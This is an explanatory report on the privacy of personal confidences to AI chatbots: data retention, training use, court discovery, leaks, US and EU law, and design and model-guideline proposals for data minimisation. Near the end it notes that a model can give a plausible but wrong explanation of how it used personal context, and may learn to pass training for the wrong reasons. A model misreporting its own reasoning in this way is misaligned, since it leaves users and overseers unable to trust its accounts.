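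Identification is harder if a model has to infer the details. At the accuracy GPT-4 achieved on Reddit profiles, it would correctly infer all three of a person's location, occupation and age only about 48% of the time, assuming that its errors are independent. A wrong guess would lead to the wrong person or to no one. The nurse stated everything herself, so a model would not have to guess.

Leaving out the illness would protect her most, but it may be what she wants to talk about. Her town probably matters much less to the advice, and leaving it out would raise the expected number of other people who match her description from 0.1 to 50.

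## Who can see what a user has confided, and what does the law protect?

Leaving out the name of a town or an employer matters most if somebody besides the user reads the conversation. The company behind the chatbot keeps a copy, its staff may read parts of it, and courts and police can often obtain it. US law protects this record much less than it protects what people tell a therapist or a lawyer. European law gives users more rights, but in practice these depend heavily on consent.

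Anyone who can unlock the user's phone could read what the user has confided. A participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues pointed out that somebody who wanted to know all the participant's deepest fears could just log in to their chatbots and read the questions.

### What companies keep and use for training

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store conversations, and their makers train models on them unless users change a setting, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). The companies may keep a conversation longer if they have flagged it.

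Anthropic (2025) extended its retention period to five years for people who let it train on their chats, and gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide. For everyone else, it still removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. Before the change, Anthropic trained only on the chats of people who had opted in (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Now it trains on chats unless people opt out, and it may still use some content from those who do, such as conversations flagged for a safety review.

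The new terms apply to new chats and to old ones the user resumes. Someone who reopens a long conversation about their marriage to ask one more question may therefore bring all of it under the new terms.

OpenAI also aims to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but a court can override that. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep records it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered most consumers' chats, including ones they had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended that September. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Probably few of the people who wrote them had any connection to the lawsuit, and a life story can still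 contain quasi-identifiers after names are removed.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders know very little about what companies remove from conversations before using them to train models. Opting out of training doesn't stop a company from storing the conversation, so it offers no protection from a court order like the one in New York.

### Reviewers, advertisers and employers

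People inside the company also read some conversations. In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and said it could keep reviewed chats for up to three years even if users deleted their own copies. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes any it finds to human reviewers, who report a user to the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others.

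*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes one such report. According to a police affidavit, a Florida man had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March 2026 that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which alerted local police in May. The police found he had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation.

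Advertisers can't read ChatGPT conversations, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI updates privacy policy as ads expand in ChatGPT*, but OpenAI can use them to choose which ads people see. The signals it uses include the current topic, past chats and memory, the trade publication PPC Land reported, and OpenAI keeps ad data for up to 30 days. Meta has used conversations with its assistant to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025, except in some places such as the European Union. When Meta announced the change, it said it would not use sensitive subjects such as health or religion to personalise ads.

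An advertiser can learn about users without seeing their chats. If a care agency pays to reach people who are discussing elderly parents, it can infer that anyone who clicks has been discussing them. A well-documented case of confidences reaching advertisers involves human therapists rather than chatbots. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' email addresses and health information with companies such as Facebook after promising to keep them private.

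Employers can often read what staff type into an account the company pays for. OpenAI, for example, lets administrators of its Enterprise plan export employees' conversations for compliance checks. People who use a work account to draft an email to their manager, and then go on to talk about their antidepressants, may have disclosed the medication to their employer.

A former employer can also gain access to a private account by suing. In a Michigan case that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe, a company accused a tyre salesman of taking its customers to a rival. His lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices, which revealed that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had deliberately withheld information, and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees.

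### How conversations reach courts and police

Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number must be higher, since police and litigants don't have to present all their evidence in court. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI has around 800 million weekly users, so this is about one account in ten million.

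That tiny fraction leaves out what seems to be the most common route, a search of the user's own phone. A company's promise to erase deleted chats doesn't protect chats the user still has in the app. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree when police ask to search their phones, although they can usually refuse unless police have a warrant. A student in Missouri who was suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed to a search in September 2025. Police found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty.

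People who file a civil lawsuit can expose what they have confided to a chatbot. A boy known as R.K.C., who was 15 when his case ended this summer, sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers introduced his ChatGPT conversations, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark. One of the boy's lawyers said that a teenager may type things he wouldn't tell a therapist, without realising that they could end up in an expert's report.

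Few people seem to know that law enforcement can subpoena chats. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, only 25% knew this. Among those who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. DuckDuckGo offers its own private chatbot, so it has a commercial reason to publicise results like these. But the survey also found that 53% did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. That is very close to the share in Grosse and Ebert's survey of British users, which makes the other figures easier to believe.

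### Leaks and shared links

Outsiders can also see conversations if a company fails to secure them. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. WotNot builds chatbots for other businesses, so many of the people affected had probably never heard of it.

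The best-known exposure of ChatGPT conversations, in the summer of 2025, came from a sharing feature rather than a break-in. Users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. In late July, the magazine Fast Company reported that Google had indexed thousands of these conversations, which anyone could find by searching for the first part of the link's address. Some contained passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. OpenAI removed the option within about a day and began removing the links from search results. In August, the news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations. Later that month, Forbes reported that Google had also indexed hundreds of thousands of conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

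The ChatGPT users had agreed to this, at least formally. But a person who ticks a box while sending a link to a friend is probably thinking about the friend. The link also shares the whole conversation up to that point, including confidences the person may have forgotten writing forty messages before the part they wanted to show.

### What is wrong when a confidence moves

Contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on the norms of the setting, can explain why this is troubling even though users chose to create the links. It describes a flow of information by its type, subject, sender, recipient and transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression but may not tell the patient's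 manager.

On this view, volunteering a secret doesn't determine who else may have it. Using a client's depression to sell something violates the norms of therapy, but a disclosure to the authorities doesn't always. In many US states, therapists may or must warn others when a client makes a serious threat, so the report about the man in Florida arguably fits those norms.

Progressive self-disclosure makes it harder to identify which norms apply because the setting can change during the conversation. The invented woman who wanted to start work later began with an office task, for which a company account and a stored draft would be normal. By her third message she was confiding as she might to a friend or a counsellor, but the terms she had accepted when she signed up still governed the record.

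*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* tested what users consider appropriate by showing 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody received their conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, its location and purpose, the subject of the conversations, whether users had been informed or asked, and whether the data had been anonymised or stripped of identifying information. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral.

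Respondents disliked nearly all the data sharing they were asked about, rating its appropriateness at 37.6 on average. Even when a hospital received anonymised conversations with users' consent, to improve their experience with AI, the estimated rating was only about 41. Not telling people lowered the rating by 4.2 points, leaving in identifying information by 2.0, and not anonymising the data by 1.4. These effects are statistically significant but small. The researchers emphasise informed consent, but their results support notice more than consent, because merely informing people scored almost the same as asking them (a difference of 0.4 points, not significant).

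The recipient and the purpose made no significant difference to the ratings. Replacing the hospital with an insurance company changed the rating by 0.3 points, and the estimates are precise enough that a large effect is unlikely. This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient should matter a great deal. Users may object to any company or institution passing on their chats, or people who rate 30 nearly identical paragraphs may stop noticing which organisation each one mentions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving each person only one or two scenarios. The result for location is less reliable, because the published appropriateness figures for China and the European Union duplicate those for two of the recipients, apparently by mistake.

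### Why a chatbot is not a lawyer or a therapist in law

Professional privilege lets people keep certain confidential communications out of court. In US federal courts, it covers conversations with lawyers to get legal advice and, since the Supreme Court decided *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, conversations with licensed psychotherapists during treatment. The privilege depends on the listener's profession, so it does not cover what a user tells a chatbot, even if the same disclosure to a therapist would be privileged.

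Protection under HIPAA, the US law on medical records, also depends on who holds the information. The law binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. The company behind a chatbot that someone uses independently is usually none of these. If a patient pastes a diagnosis into such a chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's record but not the pasted copy.

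In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the first US decision on whether privilege covers a suspect's chats with a public chatbot, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read about 31 documents that a defendant had created with Claude. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

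Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. And Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims providing it, although Rakoff thought this point was closer. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. The work product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case, did not apply because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction.

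The first reason is the strongest, and Rakoff considered it sufficient on its own. The argument about confidentiality is weaker. By Wheeler's account, until September 2025 Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in, and the policy Rakoff cites dates from February of that year. Many email providers also reserve the right to hand over messages in response to legal demands, yet people don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would lose privilege too. Rakoff left some room for such cases by accepting that a chatbot used at a lawyer's direction might count as the lawyer's agent. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026), his reasoning may also apply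 to some business-grade services when no lawyer directs their use.

Other courts have been more protective. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* (2026), a law firm's review, counts at least eight rulings in about four months. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court held that programs like ChatGPT "are tools, not persons", so using one does not reveal a litigant's work to the other side. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's account. Much of the difference from *Heppner* is because most of these litigants represented themselves and had no lawyer to direct their work. When Baker Donelson published the review, no appeals court had ruled on the question.

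Even the most generous of these rulings does little to protect ordinary confidences, because work product protection covers material that people prepare for litigation. If the woman with the antidepressants ended up in a custody dispute, nothing in these cases would keep her messages about the medication private.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers. The argument for such a privilege is that people already confide in chatbots as if it existed, and that fear of exposure could stop them from getting help. Rakoff cites the law professor Ira Robbins, who counters that every recognised privilege rests on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Privilege also withholds relevant evidence, so courts interpret it narrowly. It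 might not have helped R.K.C., because people who sue over their mental health often lose privilege even for their therapy records.

A broad privilege for chatbot conversations could also have kept evidence of what ChatGPT told a vulnerable user from the plaintiffs in the lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An 18-year-old who had talked extensively with ChatGPT killed eight people there in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without alerting police, and survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing it. The company asked the court to keep her chat logs secret, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, such as advice on weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). ChatGPT's replies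 to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case.

OpenAI also invoked the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when providers may disclose the contents of users' communications. Corley found that the company had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT, though another court could decide it does. If the act doesn't apply, ChatGPT users lack a protection that generally stops litigants from getting the contents of someone's email directly from the provider.

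### Laws on AI therapy, companions and health data

Several US states have passed laws that bear on confiding in a chatbot, but most regulate how the chatbot presents itself or who may offer therapy. Only some restrict what companies do with the record:

| State law | In force since | Main requirements | Protection for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | March 2024 | Consent to collect or share health data beyond what a requested service needs | Covers inferred health data and gives a right to deletion |
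| Utah, HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Bans selling users' messages and using them to target ads; restricts sharing |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may not leave therapeutic conversations to AI | Clients must consent before a therapist uses AI on recorded sessions |
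| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Reminders that the companion isn't human; a procedure for suicidal users | None specific to conversations |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure that a companion is AI where users might be misled; a procedure for suicidal users; extra rules for minors | Little beyond keeping personal details out of reports to the state |

The Utah law goes furthest in treating conversations as confidential, but it covers only chatbots whose makers present them as able to provide therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. The Illinois law also targets services that offer therapy. Neither law clearly covers an assistant that starts by helping with an email and gradually takes on a therapist's role, as the chatbots in Vecchione and colleagues' study did.

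A second California law, AB 489, also took effect in January 2026 and forbids AI systems to imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. This could keep users from assuming that medical privacy rules apply, as some participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study did, though some of those participants assumed it without any such hint from the chatbot. Where no specific law applies, the FTC can still act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp, but this protects users only to the extent of what the company promised.

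The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers health data whether people reveal it to a clinic or a chatbot. Article 9 forbids companies to process data about health, sexual orientation, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is often the most plausible exception for a commercial chatbot. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule extends to information that reveals such things indirectly, which matters because chatbots are so good at inference. Users can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which the company updated on August 24, is a separate policy for users in the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

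Regulators have applied these rules to companion chatbots. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and did not check their ages properly.

Consent is hard to apply to gradual disclosure. Under the GDPR it must be specific and informed, but someone who signs up for help with emails can't know that they will later write about their antidepressants. A company could ask again when the conversation turns to health, but that would mean interrupting a person in distress with a form.

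The GDPR also gives rights to the people a user mentions. The woman doesn't violate the GDPR by telling a chatbot about her mother's fall, because the law exempts purely personal activities. The exemption doesn't cover the company that stores the message. Her mother could have a right to see that record or ask for its deletion, but she would first have to know that the record exists.

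## How should an assistant handle a conversation that turns personal?

When a user starts to confide, an assistant should usually acknowledge it briefly, then ask only for details that would change its advice. The case for this is mostly indirect, because researchers have tested few of the proposed measures on real users.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him reply to his landlord, who claims he owes two months' rent. The man thinks he owes only one. In his second message, he adds that he has been off work since a diagnosis in the spring, and that money has been short since his wife moved out and they began divorce proceedings.

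The chatbot could sympathise and ask what the diagnosis is, how he is coping and what went wrong in the marriage. He may have been hoping somebody would ask, and his answers might reveal that he is in serious trouble. But the reasons for the divorce don't affect how much rent he owes. After a few more messages, the record could contain much of his medical and marital history, and he still wouldn't have his letter.

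The assistant could instead reply that it can discuss only the rent, and that he should see a doctor and a lawyer about the rest. This reply would add nothing to the record, but it could lead to bad advice. If his wife signed the lease, she may owe some of the rent too, and a long illness may entitle him to benefits or, in some places, to extra protection as a disabled tenant. He might also feel rebuffed and keep the next problem to himself, even if it is more urgent.

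In a third reply, the chatbot would say in one sentence that this is a lot to deal with at once, then ask whether his wife's name is on the lease, which payments he can prove and whether the landlord has set a deadline. It could add that his health might matter if it has reduced his income, that he needn't name the condition, and that he is welcome to talk about the rest if he wants to. This gets most of the information the advice requires while he reveals much less, but it will sometimes miss something. If the illness affects his lungs and the flat is damp, he may have a complaint of his own against the landlord, and the chatbot would only learn this by asking about the diagnosis.

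To decide whether to ask a question, the assistant can consider the plausible answers. If it would give the same advice after any of them, it doesn't need to ask. If the advice would differ, it can look for the least detailed question that separates the cases:

| Subject | What the advice depends on | A question with enough detail |
|---|---|---|
| His home | Which housing law applies | Which country or state do you live in? |
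| His illness | Whether he can pay, and whether he may qualify for benefits or protection | Has a health condition reduced your income? |
| His divorce | Who owes the rent | Did anyone else sign the lease? |

Less specific answers can make somebody much harder to identify. On average, 0.1 other people would match the invented nurse who named her town, job, age group and rare illness. If she had named a region with a tenth of the country's population instead of her town, about five others would match.

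This approach requires the assistant to identify which details it needs, and some evidence suggests that models are bad at that.

### How much personal detail does a model need?

Data minimisation means collecting only the personal information that a stated purpose needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how far users could take it when they write to a chatbot. Their software finds the personal details in a message and chooses one of three actions for each. It can keep the detail, generalise it (so that "New York" becomes "a city in the U.S."), or delete it and leave a placeholder. It looks for the combination that will

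maximise privacy(edited message), subject to usefulness(reply) ≥ γ

where γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. A more private message therefore never makes up for a reply that falls below that standard.

Suppose the tenant asks whether his landlord has given him enough notice, and mentions the landlord's name, the city and the date the lease began. In the first stage, the software edits one detail at a time and leaves the others alone. The reply is just as good without the landlord's name. Without the city, the model can't apply the right law, but "a city in England" is enough. If deleting the date and generalising it both make the reply fail, the software freezes the date, which then stays in the message.

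The second stage starts with the most private version still available, in which the name is removed, the city is generalised and the date is exact. If the reply is good enough, the search ends. Otherwise, the software creates new versions that each relax one detail by one step. One would generalise the name, and another would restore the city. It tries the more private versions first and continues until a reply passes. For *n* unfrozen details there are up to 3ⁿ versions, or 59,049 for ten details, so trying them in a good order saves a lot of time.

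The researchers trained a small model to rank the versions by privacy, using 4,840 comparisons that a larger model had labelled. The small model agreed with human annotators on 71% of test pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where the annotators largely agreed with each other. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judged whether the reply was still good enough after the software had replaced the placeholders with the original details.

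Zhou and colleagues applied the search to nine models and 533 messages. Of these, 315 were real requests to chatbots, each with at least three kinds of personal detail, and the rest were multiple-choice questions about medicine and law. The more capable models generally needed less:

| Model | Deleted in real requests | Generalised | Kept | Deleted in multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
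| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Many personal details in ordinary requests are names, addresses and the like, which a model can do without because the software restores them afterwards. For example, a model can draft a tenant's letter with a placeholder for the landlord's name. But it needs to know about the tenant's loss of income, because its advice depends on that. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people could leave out 86% of what they confide.

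Other models then tried to recover the missing details. In requests from WildChat, their first guess at a name was right 90.3% of the time with the original message and never with the edited one. For occupations, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 8.0%. But the models had to recover the exact original wording, so the results don't rule out rougher inferences, such as guessing that someone who mentions a hook turn lives in Melbourne. Zhou and colleagues also edited only single messages. In a conversation, the tenant could remove his city from one message and reveal it in the next by naming a local hospital.

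The search measures how much people could have left out of their messages, but it can't protect them directly. For open-ended requests, the software compares the replies to the original and edited messages, so the original has already gone to the model. To protect people, software would have to predict the right edits before the message leaves their device.

The researchers asked the same nine models to make that prediction in one attempt. Compared with the search results for GPT-5, the models mostly revealed too much. They tended to generalise details that they could have deleted, despite instructions saying that deletion protects more. Sometimes a model hid more than the search had and the reply was still good enough. The search therefore doesn't always find the least a user needs to reveal, and the models may overshare by more than the comparison suggests.

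This weakens the case for the third reply to the tenant, because a chatbot that asks only for what it needs has to make a similar prediction. However, choosing what to ask for differs from choosing what to delete, and current models may be better at both. In the meantime, a chatbot could give a reason with each personal question, for example that a joint tenant may share the debt, so that the user can judge whether it is worth answering.

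### Letting users edit their own messages

Some tools leave the choice to the user. Rescriber, which two of the same researchers worked on, helps people remove personal details before they send a message. Zhou and colleagues object that users of such tools go by what feels safe. They add that the tools don't guarantee a useful reply and rarely check what a reader could still infer.

The experiment by Wang, Taft and colleagues gives some support to the last point, since most participants' rewrites still gave away what they were trying to hide. ChatGPT's rewrites did better, but using it to edit a message doesn't help someone who wants to keep the details from the company. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a small model on the user's own device could edit messages before a more capable remote model sees them. The local model could recognise a landlord's name without being good at housing law,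 but it would have to predict which details the remote model will need.

### Warnings while someone is typing

Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend real-time privacy warnings, and Anvari and Wehbe describe how a mental health chatbot might give them. Software on the user's device would check each message, flag anything personal or high-risk, and let the user reword the message or send it unchanged. A high-risk message would also bring up links to helplines or campus services.

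Warnings are better timed than privacy policies, which people accept long before they think of confiding anything. People see a warning while they can still delete the sentence. Neither team has tested whether warnings change what people type. Most of the people who learned about memorisation in Zhang, Yao and colleagues' interviews were no more concerned than before, so general information about risk may have a limited effect. A warning about a particular sentence could work better.

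A privacy warning could do harm in a crisis. Anvari and Wehbe's high-risk category includes signs of a crisis, so someone who has just typed that they want to die would see a question about rephrasing. They would also see a helpline, but they could still take the question to mean that they had said too much, and stop writing. The software could drop the warning whenever a message suggests danger, but it would miss some of those messages.

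It seems safer to warn people only about details that advice rarely requires, such as passwords, card numbers and other people's full names. A notice about a phone number in pasted code is unlikely to stop anyone from talking. This leaves the most intimate disclosures without a warning, but explaining who can see the conversation would do less harm before the user begins to confide.

Anvari and Wehbe also want to teach people during the conversation. One part of their software would explain in plain language what the system does with data when a user asks or a sensitive subject comes up. Another would help users write clearer messages, with hints that become subtler as the users improve. These hints could work against the warnings, because one example invites more disclosure by asking whether the user would like to focus on stress, relationships or study pressure.

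The proposed study would have the same people use a chatbot with these features and one without them over several weeks. Anyone who started with the version with the features would still know what it had taught them when they switched to the plain one, so it would be better to give each version to a separate group. The study would measure disclosure, trust, usability and comfort, but not whether people got the help they came for. Without that measure, the chatbot could appear to succeed just by making people say less.

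### Checking a conversation before sharing it

Mollaeefar and colleagues also recommend scanning conversations before users share them. Users are no longer confiding at that point, and they have good reason to reread what they wrote because new people will see it. The scan has to happen before the link is created, because removing a link from search results doesn't delete copies in web archives.

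Their own detector gives some idea of how well a scanner might work. Suppose 80 out of 1,000 shared conversations have an issue. At the error rates experts found when they checked the detector, a scanner would flag about 55 of them and wrongly flag 129 of the other 920. Only three in ten warnings would be right, and people tend to ignore warnings that are mostly false alarms.

It would also miss many of the details that make people identifiable. The experts noted profile information, such as a job title or employer, about 68 times on average, compared with 40 for the detector. Both noted health information about equally often.

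A scanner would need to read more than the user's own messages, which were all this detector read. While checking conversations by hand, the researchers found that some users had uploaded CVs and prescriptions, and that some chatbots had revealed details saved from earlier conversations. A simpler safeguard that might help as much is to let people share two or three messages of their choice instead of the whole conversation, so that something they confided an hour earlier would stay out of the link by default.

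### When to use what a chatbot remembers

Few people will think to open a temporary chat before they confide in an assistant, so the assistant could ask at the end of a personal conversation whether to leave it out of memory. By then the user knows what the conversation contains. Even if the assistant leaves it out, the operator may still keep a copy.

A chatbot that has the user's permission to remember personal details still has to decide when to use each one. Guo and colleagues point out that someone may allow a chatbot to keep a detail without wanting it used everywhere or mentioned openly. Their interviewees wanted different kinds of control. One asked the chatbot to check before each use, while others cared more about inspecting, correcting and deleting what it had kept.

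The researchers wrote a set of instructions called Reconsider, which gives a model five checks for each remembered detail:

- Is it still true?
- Has the user closed the subject or set a condition on its use?
- Would it improve the reply?
- Is there a reason to use it now?
- How much of it does the reply need?

If a detail fails one check, passing another doesn't make up for it. After the checks, the model ignores the detail, lets it shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

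Using a personal detail without mentioning it could help the hypothetical woman whose husband doesn't know she takes antidepressants. When she asks for wines for their anniversary dinner, a chatbot could include some alcohol-free options without saying why. A chatbot without access to the detail couldn't take it into account, and one that explained its suggestions would reveal her secret. Even unexplained options might make her husband wonder, and Guo and colleagues warn that an indirect reference can also cross a boundary.

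In a test of Reconsider with five models and 80 scenarios, two language models judged the 400 pairs of replies and chose Reconsider's more often, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The advantage was statistically reliable for three of the five models, but not for GPT or Claude. The scenarios came from the same interviews as the instructions, which probably favours Reconsider, and the judges' scores varied with the family of the model being judged. No users rated the replies, so it is unknown whether people would prefer Reconsider's.

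### Being honest about confidentiality

Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality before treatment begins. This explanation is even more important from a chatbot in a therapist role, because the role suggests legal protection that mostly doesn't exist. A third of Kwesi and colleagues' participants assumed they had such protection even with ordinary chatbots.

A useful statement would briefly tell users that the company stores the conversation, whether staff may read it, what happens when they delete it, and that a court may be able to obtain it. It should come before the first intimate question. The assistant should avoid assurances such as "this stays between us" because they encourage the false sense of privacy that the statement is meant to prevent.

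The main objection to honesty is that it could stop people from getting help. The evidence is mixed. Some of Cox and colleagues' participants were more comfortable with a chatbot that promised to forget them, but Lee's participants remained as open after sharing their answers with a professional. Honesty may reduce openness less than one would expect. A proper test would compare therapist chatbots with and without the statement and measure how much help people got.

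Even if some people would say less after learning about a chatbot's data practices, a false sense of security would be a poor way to keep them talking. It would most harm those with the most to lose from exposure, such as a parent in a custody dispute. If someone is in immediate danger, though, the chatbot should deal with the danger first and explain its data practices later.

Operators should write the statement, put it in the system prompt and update it whenever the policy changes, rather than leave the model to make it up. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers the model rather than the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and monitoring. A model that improvises could describe a policy its operator doesn't have.

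### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models become more capable, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the new version's five core values bear directly on personal conversations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" includes attending to people's circumstances and following social and professional norms, while "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

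A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers what models should do with memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't use or mention a detail merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the detail is out of date, that the model has misunderstood it, or that the wrong people will see it. It should separate what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. It also may not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows this is true. This rule would prevent a promise to forget like the one in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

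The section also requires contextual integrity. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes the section's example, in which a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy later asks it for a message to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy.

Few people would disagree with that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases. The tenant's letter is more difficult because a landlord who learns of his illness might give him more time, or might decide that he will never be able to pay. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, when a user may come to regret something, such as sending an angry email, the model can raise the considerations but shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. The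 chatbot could therefore leave the illness out of the first draft, explain how mentioning it might help or hurt, and let him choose.

Two of the requirements for using personal context are hard to meet together. In Mowshowitz's summary, models should work personal information into replies silently or naturally where possible. But KIberblick reports that users should never have to wonder whether personalisation made an answer worse. Models must answer fully and accurately when asked how they used context, but people won't ask about an influence they haven't noticed. KIberblick suggests checking compliance by asking the model why it personalised a reply, but this is a weak check because a model can give a plausible explanation that is wrong.

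OpenAI (2025) committed in an earlier version of the Spec to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI. Mowshowitz found the group of principles that includes this commitment unchanged in the 2026 version. The new version also puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information when explaining the purpose of its highest-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override.

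Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour than on listing rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the constitution, Anthropic says it wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

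Asking about a user's other sources of support can conflict with data minimisation. If the tenant wants to talk about his divorce, a chatbot might try to guard against dependence by asking whether he has a friend or relative he can confide in. His answer could reveal that he is isolated, or add somebody else's name to the record. The question still seems worth asking, because the answer would change what a good listener says next. The rule of asking only what would change the advice therefore has to count emotional support as help. Otherwise it would rule out questions a chatbot needs to ask to help a lonely man.

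### Do the models comply?

OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use don't yet fully follow the Spec, and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the document, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible with few examples. Newer models complied more often than older ones. The company believes most of this improvement is real, although a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules.

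*SpecEval* (2025), which doesn't rely on a company's assessment of its own models, compared 16 models from six developers with the developers' published guidelines and found that the models didn't always follow them. Those models are now old, and the overall result is weak evidence about privacy in particular.

A test with a few examples of each rule could catch a model that reveals a pregnancy to colleagues, but it would be less likely to catch one that asks a single unnecessary question in every reply for an hour. To catch that pattern, testers would need long conversations and a way to decide which questions were unnecessary. They could adapt Zhou and colleagues' method by giving the model different answers to its question and comparing the advice that follows. If the tenant's letter is the same whether he names diabetes or depression, he didn't need to name his condition. Testers would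 have to judge emotional support separately, since a kind reply may properly depend on his answer even when the letter doesn't.

### When personal conversation is profitable

A company can make money from longer and more personal conversations, through subscriptions to a companion chatbot or ads based on what people discuss. It can also make money by keeping conversations private, as DuckDuckGo tries to do with its chatbot, but only if customers can tell which chatbots protect their privacy.

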